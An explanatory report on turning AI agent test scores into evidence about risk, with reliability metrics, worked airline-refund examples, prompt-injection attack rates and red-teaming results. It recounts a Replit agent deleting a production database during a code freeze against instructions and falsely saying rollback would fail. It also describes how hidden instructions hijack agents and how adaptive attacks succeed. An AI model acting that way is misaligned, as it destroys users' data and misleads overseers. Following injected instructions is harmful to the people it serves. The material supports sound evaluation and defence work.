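# Safety and robustness metrics for AI agents as evidence in risk management and compliance

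## What does it mean to use an agent's test score as evidence about risk?

An AI agent is an AI model combined with software and tools that let it take actions towards a goal over many steps. Companies use agents to write and run code, manage databases and handle customers' bookings and refunds. Developers test agents before release and score the results, for example by the share of tasks an agent completes or the share of attacks that succeed against it. Engineers use these scores to find faults and compare versions, while other people use them to decide whether an agent is safe enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, notes that companies and governments partly rely on test results for major decisions about releasing models.

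A score records what an agent did in a test, whereas a statement about risk concerns possible future harm to particular people in real use. Using the score as evidence about risk therefore requires an argument with several steps, each open to its own objections.

### Agents, runs and scores

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives a description of agents that government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union have agreed on. An agent uses tools such as a web browser, makes one decision after another in a loop, and determines for itself how to get the task done. The software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that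 anyone who tests an agent tests the model and the scaffold together. If a customer puts the same model into a different scaffold, the result is a different agent, and the developer's score may no longer apply to it.

A test task has fixed starting conditions and a criterion of success. One attempt by an agent at one task is a run (many testers say "trial"). Models vary in their output, so an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Testers therefore usually repeat each task. The full sequence of actions in a run is its trajectory. A metric is a rule for calculating a number from observed behaviour. The simplest divides the number of successful runs by the total number of runs. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which testers use to compare models or agents. One benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer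 and uses a database to issue refunds, change bookings and process cancellations. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on τ-bench and a benchmark of general assistant tasks.

Agents need different tests from chatbots because they act. A tester can grade a chatbot's answer by sending a prompt and reading the reply, but an agent's reply may be the least informative part of the test. In an example from Anthropic, a booking agent ends by saying that the flight is booked, and the tester has to check whether the database holds a reservation. Some errors don't show up in the database either. An agent that pays the right refund without checking who is asking leaves the same entry as one that checked, and a tester can tell the two apart only by reading the trajectory, the record of the steps the agent took. Anthropic's sample test for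 a refund task therefore checks that the database lists the refund as processed and that the trajectory contains an identity check and a payment of no more than 100. It also uses a second model to grade the tone of the conversation.

The number of steps matters too, because later steps build on earlier mistakes. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent and never caught, it completes a 50-step task without error in only about 61% of runs (0.99 to the power of 50). Some mistakes also can't be undone. A person can ignore a bad answer but may be unable to recover a deleted file or a payment sent to a stranger.

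### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, whose product builds software from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live company database during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to production systems (the ones real users depend on). The deleted data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The agent also told him, incorrectly, that a rollback, which restores an earlier state of the data, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data by hand.

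Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced new safeguards, including automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which users can plan with the agent without exposing their code to it.

Rabanser and colleagues cite the case as an example of the gap between benchmark performance and results in use, because internal assessments had found the agent capable. They also point out that an average success rate counts a harmless formatting error and a deleted file equally. Lemkin's run would count as one failure, the same as a run that returned a table with the columns in the wrong order.

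The safeguards that Masad listed limit what an agent can reach when it ignores instructions, or make the damage easier to repair. None of them makes the model more likely to follow instructions. They could therefore have greatly reduced the risk to customers without changing a score for how often the agent ignores instructions.

### Risk and its management

Risk is possible harm, taken together with its probability and its severity. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines the term in Article 3 by the same two factors. Rabanser and colleagues turn the definition into a formula with roots in classical risk analysis:

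risk = P(violation) × E(severity, given a violation)

A violation is an action that breaks a stated limit on what the agent may do, P is its probability, and E is the average severity of the violations that occur. The product of P and E is useful, but it can hide a rare but severe violation. A thousand violations that cost 10 euros each add up to the same total as one that costs 10,000 euros, but few companies would regard them as the same problem. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look fine on average.

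The calculations use an invented example. An airline receives 200,000 refund requests a year, about 550 a day, and wants an agent to handle them. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the booking, applies the fare rules and confirms the customer's identity. It then issues a payment, refuses the request or passes it to an employee. In the airline's first plan, the agent issues payments without an employee approving them first.

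The airline would manage risk in a cycle. It first identifies what could go wrong: the agent might pay too much, pay the wrong person, refuse a refund that the airline owes, or disclose one passenger's data to another. It estimates how often each of these would happen and what each would cost. It then decides whether the total is acceptable, preferably after checking how often its current staff make the same mistakes. If not, it reduces the risk, perhaps by requiring an employee to approve payments above a set amount. Once the agent is in service, the airline monitors it through complaints and samples of real decisions, and repeats the cycle when the model, the fare rules or fraudsters' methods change.

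Bengio and colleagues divide the same work into identification, analysis and evaluation, mitigation, and governance, which settles who in an organisation makes decisions and who is accountable for the results. Test scores mostly help to estimate risk, but they also help to check whether a safeguard works and whether an updated agent has got worse. They help much less with identification, since a benchmark covers only the failures its designers thought of. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that red-teaming, in which a team of testers deliberately searches for weaknesses, can miss risks, so finding none does not show that the risk is low.

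### Who relies on the score

Risk management is easy to confuse with three neighbouring activities that use the same test results.

Compliance means meeting a rule, and a company can comply and still run a large risk. *Risk levels*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists customer service chatbots among the applications that face minimal rules or none under the AI Act. If the airline's agent falls into that class, the airline could comply fully with the Act while the agent pays fraudsters every day. A company can also break a documentation rule without harming anyone.

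Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product or organisation meets stated requirements. Article 3 of the AI Act limits the term to showing that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements for such systems.

Assurance is the broadest of the three. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes it as a way to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy an AI system is. The company that built the system, the company that uses it or an outside firm can do this. An independent report published by the UK government compares assurance to accounting, where an auditor's work lets investors trust figures they cannot check themselves. According to the same report, assurance can address both compliance with existing rules and more open-ended risks. In safety engineering, assurance usually takes the form of an assurance case, a structured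 argument from evidence to a conclusion about safety.

The people who receive a score want different things from it. The developer wants to know whether the new version is better than the old one and fit for release. The deployer, here the airline, wants to know what will happen with its own customers and money. An auditor must judge whether the evidence supports the company's claims about its agent. A regulator must decide whether the agent complies with the law, and may also have to compare it with other companies' products.

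Most benchmarks give an insurer little help in pricing losses. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on underwriting agent risks, argues that a pass or fail on a task does not show the value of the assets at stake, whether a loss would support an insurance claim, or how large the rare, very expensive losses could be.

None of these parties has all the information needed to judge an agent's risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes responsibility for that risk as spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and the open-source community, and concludes that none of them can ensure an agent's reliability and security alone. In the airline's case, the developer knows how the model behaved in its tests and the airline knows what a wrong refund costs, so they need each other's knowledge to estimate the risk. Such parties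 share benchmark results because the results are compact and cheap to produce. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST expects procurement specialists and business decision-makers, as well as technical staff, to read these results, and cautions that benchmarks cannot meet every objective of an evaluation.

### From score to claim

Suppose the airline's agent handles 950 of 1,000 test requests correctly, a score of 95%. The airline might use that score to estimate how the agent will behave in use, estimate the risk from that behavior, decide to deploy the agent, and then state publicly that it is safe. Each step needs its own justification, and a strong justification for one step does not make up for a weak one for another.

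**From the score to behaviour in use.** If the 5% error rate carried over to real use, the airline could expect 10,000 mishandled requests a year. It may not carry over, because the test conditions may have been different. The 1,000 test requests may have come from polite simulated customers with complete paperwork, while real customers can be vague, angry or dishonest. The developer may also have used a different scaffold from the airline's. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science distinguishes construct validity from external validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it is said to measure. A test of polite conversation, for example, is a poor measure of whether an agent makes correct payments. External validity is whether test results hold in real use. The Network advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before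 they run a test, partly because the definition limits what they may claim afterwards.

**From behaviour to risk.** The same 95% score can correspond to different losses. If all 10,000 errors were refunds that fell 5 euros short, customers would lose 50,000 euros in total, and the airline could repay anyone who complained. If 9,500 of the errors were needless referrals to staff and the other 500 were payments of 600 euros to people with no right to them, the airline would lose 300,000 euros, much of which it could not recover. To tell these cases apart, the airline needs a count of errors by type and its own figures on what each type costs.

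Anyone using a test score as evidence about risk also has to specify whose harm they are counting. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy during a flight-booking task in the successor to τ-bench. The test marked the run as a failure, though Anthropic considered the solution better for the customer. A real airline might well have considered it a failure too.

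No measurement can settle how much loss the airline should accept. The airline has to decide that based on how it plans to use the agent. Researchers at Princeton University argue in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that 90% accuracy may be adequate for an agent that assists a person and inadequate for one that works alone. With the same 95% score, the airline could reasonably let its agent draft refund decisions for staff to approve but not let it issue refunds unsupervised. Such decisions get little outside scrutiny. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

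**From the decision to a claim.** The airline may now want to tell passengers, a regulator or its insurer that the agent is safe. They did not see the tests, and many will hear only the score. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "evaluation deception" for results that are valid in a narrow test setting but that people read as evidence of broader safety, which can happen without anyone lying. An outsider can examine the claim that the agent handled 95% of 1,000 simulated refund requests correctly if the airline also discloses which version it tested, with which tools and payment limits, and who ran the test. If the airline says only that the agent is safe, the outsider has to trust every earlier step in its reasoning, including its private judgement of how much loss is tolerable.

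## How is an agent's reliability measured?

Reliability describes how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent performs, rather than how often it succeeds on average. Engineers in older fields define it more strictly, as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition can't yet be applied to agents because it requires an agreed meaning of failure, a known pattern of demands and fixed operating conditions, and agents have none of these. If the airline's refund agent pays the right amount but skips the identity check, someone has to decide whether that counts as a failure before anyone can calculate a failure rate.

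Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say in *New Paper*, a post about their work, that the AI industry lacks good tools for measuring reliability. They offer twelve metrics that a tester can calculate from ordinary test runs. The metrics cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, four categories the researchers took from safety practice in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and other industries. Every score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The framework excludes deliberate attacks, and "safety" covers only the harm an agent does by mistake in ordinary work.

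### Consistency

Suppose the airline tests two agents and both succeed on 70% of runs. Agent A always solves the same 70% of tasks and always fails the rest, while Agent B has a 70% chance of solving any task. If the airline found that A's failures all involved group bookings, for example, it could send those to staff. B might fail on any request, and a passenger refused a refund in the morning might get one by asking again in the afternoon.

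Outcome consistency separates the two agents. For each task, the tester takes the share of runs that succeeded, p, and calculates how far it lies from an even split. Doubling p, subtracting 1 and squaring the result gives 1 for a task the agent always solves or never solves, and 0 for one it solves half the time. The score is the average over all tasks:

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

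Agent A scores 1. Agent B scores 0.4², or 0.16.

The figure for B assumes that the tester knows B's true success rate, p. Five runs give only a rough estimate of p, which is on average further from 0.5 than p itself, so B's measured score would be about 0.33. Two agents' consistency scores are therefore comparable only if both had the same number of runs per task.

The study's first preprint used a version of this formula that gave 0 to any task with mixed results, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard that accompanies the study. The corrected formula gives 0.36 for four successes in five runs and 0.04 for three in five.

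An agent that always fails is also perfectly consistent. Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, has an outcome consistency of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 20.5% in Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The measure pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent solves on all of k runs, avoids this problem because it counts only successes. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) takes the measure from Yao and colleagues, the creators of τ-bench, and uses success on a single run to represent capability and success on every run to represent reliability. For example, two agents, A and B, could both average 70% success on a single run. If A solves the same tasks every time, it solves 70% of tasks on all five runs. If B has an independent 70% chance of solving each task on each run, it solves about 17% of tasks on all five (0.7 to the power of 5).

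The similar-looking pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k runs succeeds, and it reverses the ranking. A still gets 70%, but B gets 99.8%. That may be a fair measure for a programmer who can try five versions of some code and keep the one that works, but it would be a poor one for a refund agent, because its first payment goes out even if it is wrong.

Two more metrics compare the actions an agent takes in different runs of the same task. The first compares how often each type of action occurs, and the second compares their order. For example, the refund agent might look up the booking, check the customer's identity and then pay in one run, but pay before checking the identity in the next. The first metric is 1 because the mix of actions is identical. The second counts the single edits needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence and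 subtracts the result from 1. Here, two edits are needed and each sequence has three actions, so the score is 0.33. The low score reflects a real problem, since an identity check after the payment can't stop the money from going to the wrong person.

The last consistency metric, resource consistency, measures how much an agent's cost, time and number of calls to outside services vary between runs. Rabanser and colleagues describe a data-analysis agent that might use 1,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) for one request and 50,000 for an identical one, which would make budgeting very hard.

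### Robustness

Repeating a test under identical conditions says little about what happens when conditions change. To measure robustness, the tester runs the same tasks again with something altered and divides the new accuracy by the old:

robustness = accuracy under altered conditions ÷ accuracy under normal conditions (at most 1)

If the refund agent handles 95% of requests correctly in their original wording and 76% when customers phrase them differently, its robustness to rephrasing is 0.76 / 0.95 = 0.80. Dividing by the original accuracy keeps the score separate from capability. Claude 3 Haiku has low accuracy on the airline tasks but scores 1.00 for robustness to rephrasing because rephrasing did not reduce its accuracy.

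Rabanser and colleagues apply the ratio to three kinds of change. To test rephrasing, they had GPT-4o rewrite each task in five ways, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments but no loss of information. To test changes in the environment, they renamed data fields and switched date and time formats, as a software update might. To test faults, they injected errors such as timeouts and server errors into the agent's tool calls, each with a probability of 0.2.

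The fault test is milder than that number suggests. In the code printed in the paper, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, and the retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of succeeding. All three fail about one time in ten (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent would encounter an error on only about 2% of its calls.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a collection of agent metrics, lists these three kinds of robustness and a fourth, robustness to engineered attacks, which needs different tests.

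### Predictability

An agent that sometimes fails is easier to use safely if it warns users when its work may be wrong. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. An airline could use such ratings to pass doubtful refunds to an employee, if the ratings help distinguish the agent's successes from its failures.

Calibration measures whether stated confidence matches actual success rates. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that the agent rates a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent can have one without the other. If an airline's refund agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the airline decide which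 refunds to check.

The Brier score reflects both. The tester records each outcome as 1 for a success or 0 for a failure, subtracts it from the stated confidence and squares the difference. In the usual form of the score, lower is better, so Rabanser and colleagues subtract the average from 1:

predictability = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

The agent that always reports 70% confidence scores 0.79. One that reports 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures scores 0.97. An agent that always reports 100% scores 0.70, which equals its accuracy. An agent that is always certain can therefore raise its predictability score just by solving more tasks, without getting better at spotting its mistakes, which is a weakness in the metric.

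### Violations and their severity

For the safety metrics, a second AI model acts as judge. It reads the trajectory and looks for violations of a list of constraints. On the airline tasks these cover customers' personal data, unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, identity checks and attempts to talk the agent out of its policy. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. The harm metric covers only the tasks with one. Each gets the weight of its worst violation, which is 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Harm is 1 minus the average weight, so a high score means mild violations. The two combine into the safety score:

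safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × their average severity weight)

Suppose one refund agent commits a low-severity violation in 10% of tasks. Its score is 1 − 0.10 × 0.25, or 0.975. Another commits a high-severity violation in 2.5% of tasks, and its score is 1 − 0.025 × 1, also 0.975. Over the airline's 200,000 requests a year, the first agent would commit 20,000 low-severity violations and the second 5,000 high-severity ones.

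The two agents tie because the weights treat one serious violation as equal to four minor ones. An airline might weigh them very differently. If a minor violation costs it 5 euros and a serious one 600, the ratio is 120 to 1, and the second agent is 30 times as expensive. The scale also stops at 1, so a wrong payment and the loss of a whole customer database could carry the same weight. The boundaries between the levels are debatable too. The judge's instructions place exposure of personal data between 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale and label that range "high", but the researchers' conversion gives those scores a medium weight.

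*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the severity of agent failures is commonly heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, violated a constraint in 64% of its airline tasks and has a safety score of 0.55, but including safety as a fourth equal part would lower its overall reliability only from 0.70 to 0.66.

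Reporting safety separately doesn't distinguish the two agents that tie at 0.975, because the safety score is itself an average. A deployer needs to see compliance and severity separately. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) goes further and proposes that financial firms drop the composite score and have testers set minimum results before the runs begin.

### Results for 15 models

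The Princeton researchers first tested 14 models and drew on the preprint of that work in their comments to NIST, Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*. The version published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026 covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They also worked on 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. Earlier reviewers had verified those 26 and found errors in the other 24. The protocol called for five runs per task. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero for models that allowed it.

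Their main conclusion is that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The table gives airline scores for three pairs of older and newer models, and for Claude 3 Haiku. The Google figures come from Princeton University's *Provider* page on the company, and the OpenAI figures from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

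| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Robustness to rephrasing | Calibration | Discrimination | Compliance | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
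| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The newer model in each pair is more reliable overall, and the gain from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash is sizable. The contrast with accuracy is partly due to scale, since the 15 agents' averages over both benchmarks range from 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in reliability. Even the lowest reliability score is high, mainly because nearly all the agents do well on robustness.

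**Consistency.** Rabanser and colleagues found that outcome consistency was modest in all the models and that smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a task. Agents chose similar types of action each time but put them in different orders. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page lists GPT-5.5's consistency on GAIA as 0.71 for the mix of actions and 0.53 for their order.

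The combined consistency score can hide an improvement that customers would notice. On the airline tasks, it rose only from 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.78 for 3.5 Flash. The score for outcomes rose by 0.13, but the score for steps fell by about half as much, and averaging these two with the score for resources made the remaining gain smaller. A passenger cares about the outcome, while an auditor who has to trace how the agent reached its decisions would also care about the steps.

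Some of the differences between models come from very few tasks. Every airline accuracy in the table is a multiple of 1/78, which fits three runs on each of the 26 tasks better than the five runs stated in the paper. If there were three runs per task, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and Claude 3 Haiku on seven.

**Robustness.** Most agents scored high when faults were introduced or data formats changed, though one scored only 0.62 for faults on GAIA. The high scores are limited evidence of robustness because few errors reached the agents and, as the researchers say, the changes covered only some of what agents meet in practice. Scores differed more between models when requests were rephrased, ranging from 0.66 to 1.00 on GAIA. The researchers think misreading a request does less harm in the airline tasks because it still leads to one of a few valid actions, whereas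 on GAIA it can lead the agent to run a different web search.

**Predictability.** Calibration improved clearly in recent models, but discrimination did not consistently improve. GPT-5.5 improved on both in the airline tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.81 on calibration in those tasks, but its discrimination score of 0.52 is close to guessing. Its calibration and predictability scores (0.81 and 0.82) almost equal its accuracy, as they would for an agent that is nearly always certain. About half of its gain in overall reliability over Gemini 2.5 Flash comes from predictability, and higher accuracy alone can explain that half. On GAIA, its calibration rose from the older model's 0.63 to 0.79, while its discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. An airline that used this agent's confidence to choose which refunds to check would gain little from the better calibration.

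**Safety.** Recent models broke the constraints less often. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in all of them. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but the dashboard shows more severe ones for some models. GPT-5.5, for example, has a harm score of 0.40 on the airline tasks, so its violations had an average weight of 0.6, above the weight for medium severity. They occurred in only about 6% of cases.

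The same model can have quite different reliability scores on the two benchmarks. Princeton University's *Agent* page on GPT-5.5 gives the model an overall reliability of 0.89 on the airline tasks and 0.79 on GAIA. According to the dashboard, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor. A company can't assume that a reliability score from one kind of work will hold for another.

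### Limits of the framework

Rabanser and colleagues tested each benchmark with a single scaffold and acknowledge that another could produce a different profile. They also acknowledge that their choice of metrics and the equal weights in the averages are subjective. GPT-4o judged the trajectories for the safety metrics and makes errors, so a change in a safety score may partly reflect its scoring accuracy. Setting the temperature to zero removes one source of variation and may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

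More consistency isn't always better. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well but be of little use, and an agent that follows one fixed sequence of steps may adapt badly when something blocks it. Users of these metrics can drop or reweight them to suit the job. That flexibility makes sense for a developer, but it also means that two companies can report "reliability" scores based on different metrics or weights.

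*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adds recoverability and governability as two dimensions for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory. The Replit deletion shows why recovery should be measured separately. The harm depended heavily on whether Lemkin could get the data back, and none of the twelve metrics measures that directly.

The results are also becoming outdated. In late November 2026, the newest model on the dashboard was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released in May, and the Princeton team had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8.

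### Does greater capability make the metrics redundant?

Making models more capable would make them reliable if they reached perfect accuracy, because a model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report full confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but argue that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and they expect benchmark designers to keep writing harder tasks as models improve. Below perfect accuracy, two equally accurate models can fail in very different ways, as agents A and B do.

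For outcome consistency, the objection gets stronger well before accuracy reaches 100%. At 70% accuracy, the score can range from 0.16 to 1, depending on how the failures are spread across tasks, while at 95% it can't fall below 0.81. The spread of failures still matters at 95% accuracy, though. An agent that always fails the same tasks solves 95% of them on all five runs, while one whose failures are spread evenly solves only 77% on all five.

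The objection is weaker for robustness, because accuracy on the original wording doesn't measure how an agent performs when customers write differently. On GAIA, one agent with an accuracy of 68.5% had a rephrasing score of 0.77, while another with an accuracy of 34.4% had a rephrasing score of 1.00. The objection is weakest for safety, because a refund agent that never checked anyone's identity could have an accuracy of 100% as long as no fraudster wrote in.

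## How are resistance to attack, refusal of misuse and misaligned behaviour measured?

Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their framework, so a high reliability score describes only how an agent behaves among people who mean no harm. The airline's refund agent will also meet fraudsters, who may hide instructions in a document it reads or openly ask it to help with a fraud. The agent may also overstep its limits to finish a task, even when nobody wants it to.

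Testers measure resistance to attack, refusal of misuse and misaligned behaviour separately, but most results are percentages, which makes them easy to mix up. A 3% attack success rate is a share of attacks, while a 3% rate of misaligned behaviour is a share of test situations designed to give the model a chance to misbehave, so neither can be read as a share of the airline's refund requests.

### Prompt injection

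Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a file. CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre (renamed CAISSI later in 2026), calls these attacks "agent hijacking". The terms are not yet settled. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft open for comment until 18 December 2026, proposes a common vocabulary for attacks on AI systems.

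CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that this weakness arises because an agent generally receives its developer's instructions and outside data as one combined input, so it can follow text in the data as if it were an instruction. For the refund agent, outside data includes every message and attachment that a passenger sends.

The basic metric is a simple ratio:

attack success rate = attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants ÷ all attempts

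AgentDojo, a test framework that researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024, simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a messaging service and a bank. Each scenario pairs a legitimate task from the user with a malicious task from an attacker. Software then checks the state of the simulated environment and counts the attack as a success if the agent completed the malicious task.

An agent that stops working whenever it reads something odd would score well on attack success rate alone. AgentDojo therefore also measures success under attack, the share of scenarios in which the agent does what its user asked and nothing the attacker wanted. Suppose the airline plants attacks in 200 test requests. The agent handles the refund correctly and ignores the attack in 170 of them, follows the attack in 10, and does neither in the other 20. Its attack success rate is 5% and its success under attack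 is 85%. If it handled 95% of the same requests correctly without attacks, the attacks lowered its success rate by ten percentage points, and the attack success rate accounts for only half of that drop. An agent that passed all 200 requests to staff would score 0% on both measures.

CAISI tested an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the workspace tasks, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know a company's system in detail.

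That model is long out of date, but the measurement problem remains. Both tests used the same agent. A buyer who saw only the 11% figure would have learned how the agent coped with attacks known when the developer trained it or soon after, which is rarely what the buyer wants to know.

CAISI also examined the results for individual tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time across five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying and deleting the user's files and demanding a ransom. The large data theft succeeded less often than some of the others but would have done far more damage. Running a malicious program was both damaging and often successful.

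**Repeated attempts.** An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Unless the airline limits refund requests, a fraudster could send 100 of them for almost nothing, so a 1% attack success rate should give the airline little reassurance.

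The formula can also overstate the danger. When CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had the same independent 57% chance, at least one success in 25 attempts would be almost certain. The likely explanation is that some attacks almost never work on some tasks, however often they are repeated. An attacker who changes the attack after each failure may succeed more often. Testers can't calculate the effect of repeated attempts from a single-attempt rate alone, so they have to measure it.

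**Competitions.** People who can change their methods test agents more realistically than a fixed list of attacks does. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest hosted by Gray Swan, an AI security company. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each model.

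The fact that every model failed is of little use to a buyer, because attempts averaged more than 19,000 per model and a single success counted as a breach. The differences between models are more useful. CAISI reports that the number of successful attacks varied sharply and did not consistently follow capability, so an airline can't assume that the most capable model is also the hardest to hijack.

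An earlier contest shows that agents can be easy to break even when a small share of attacks succeeds. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, of which a little over 60,000, or about 3.3%, succeeded. Yet nearly all the agents broke most of the policies under test within 10 to 100 attempts. This is roughly what the formula predicts, since 100 independent attempts at 3.3% would succeed at least once about 97% of the time. The success rate in a contest also depends on the participants, because careless attempts lower it without making any agent safer.

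Attacks in the CAISI contest often transferred from one model to another, but mostly from more robust models to weaker ones. A test set built from attacks on weak models will therefore make a robust model look better than it would against attacks developed on similarly robust models.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines both approaches in its July 2026 tests of a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. CAISI placed the model in a simulated workspace and used four malicious tasks and three routes of attack: emails, calendar entries and documents. For each combination of task and route, CAISI picked the most effective of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios and measured its success on another. This imitates an attacker who practises first, and measuring success on new scenarios prevents a lucky result in practice from inflating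 the rate. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. It tracked the success rate of the best attack found as the system tried more candidates, and repeated the search five times. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not for as long as the closed US models. It would have had a perfect score on the public attacks alone. This second test covered only one malicious task and one route, and CAISI concludes only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

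The second result is more useful to the airline because a curve of attack success against effort lets it compare the work an attacker would need to do with the money the attacker could steal. A payment limit of 100 euros might then protect the airline better than a slightly more robust model.

### Harmful requests

In a misuse test, the user intends the harm. For example, a passenger might ask the refund agent to write a false medical certificate to support a claim. The simplest metric is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the agent declines. This is a reasonable start for a chatbot, but an agent that agrees to a harmful task may still fail to carry it out.

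AgentHarm, which Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues published in 2024, contains 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment. To complete a task, the agent must take several steps using simulated tools. Each task has a scoring guide that gives credit for partial completion. Software checks most of the steps, while a second model judges whether the agent refused and grades some of the text it wrote. Each task also has a harmless counterpart that requires similar skills, so testers can tell whether a low score comes from refusal or lack of skill.

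Suppose two agents each receive 100 harmful requests. The first refuses 80 and fully completes the other 20. The second refuses only 20, but it gets on average a quarter of the way through the remaining 80. Both have a completion score of 20%:

0.20 × 100% = 0.80 × 25% = 20%

If the second agent's developer improves the model so that it finishes whatever it starts, its completion score rises to 80%, even though it is no more willing to help. Someone who saw only the completion score would think the agent had become more willing, when it had only become more competent. The refusal rate alone would not show the increase in danger.

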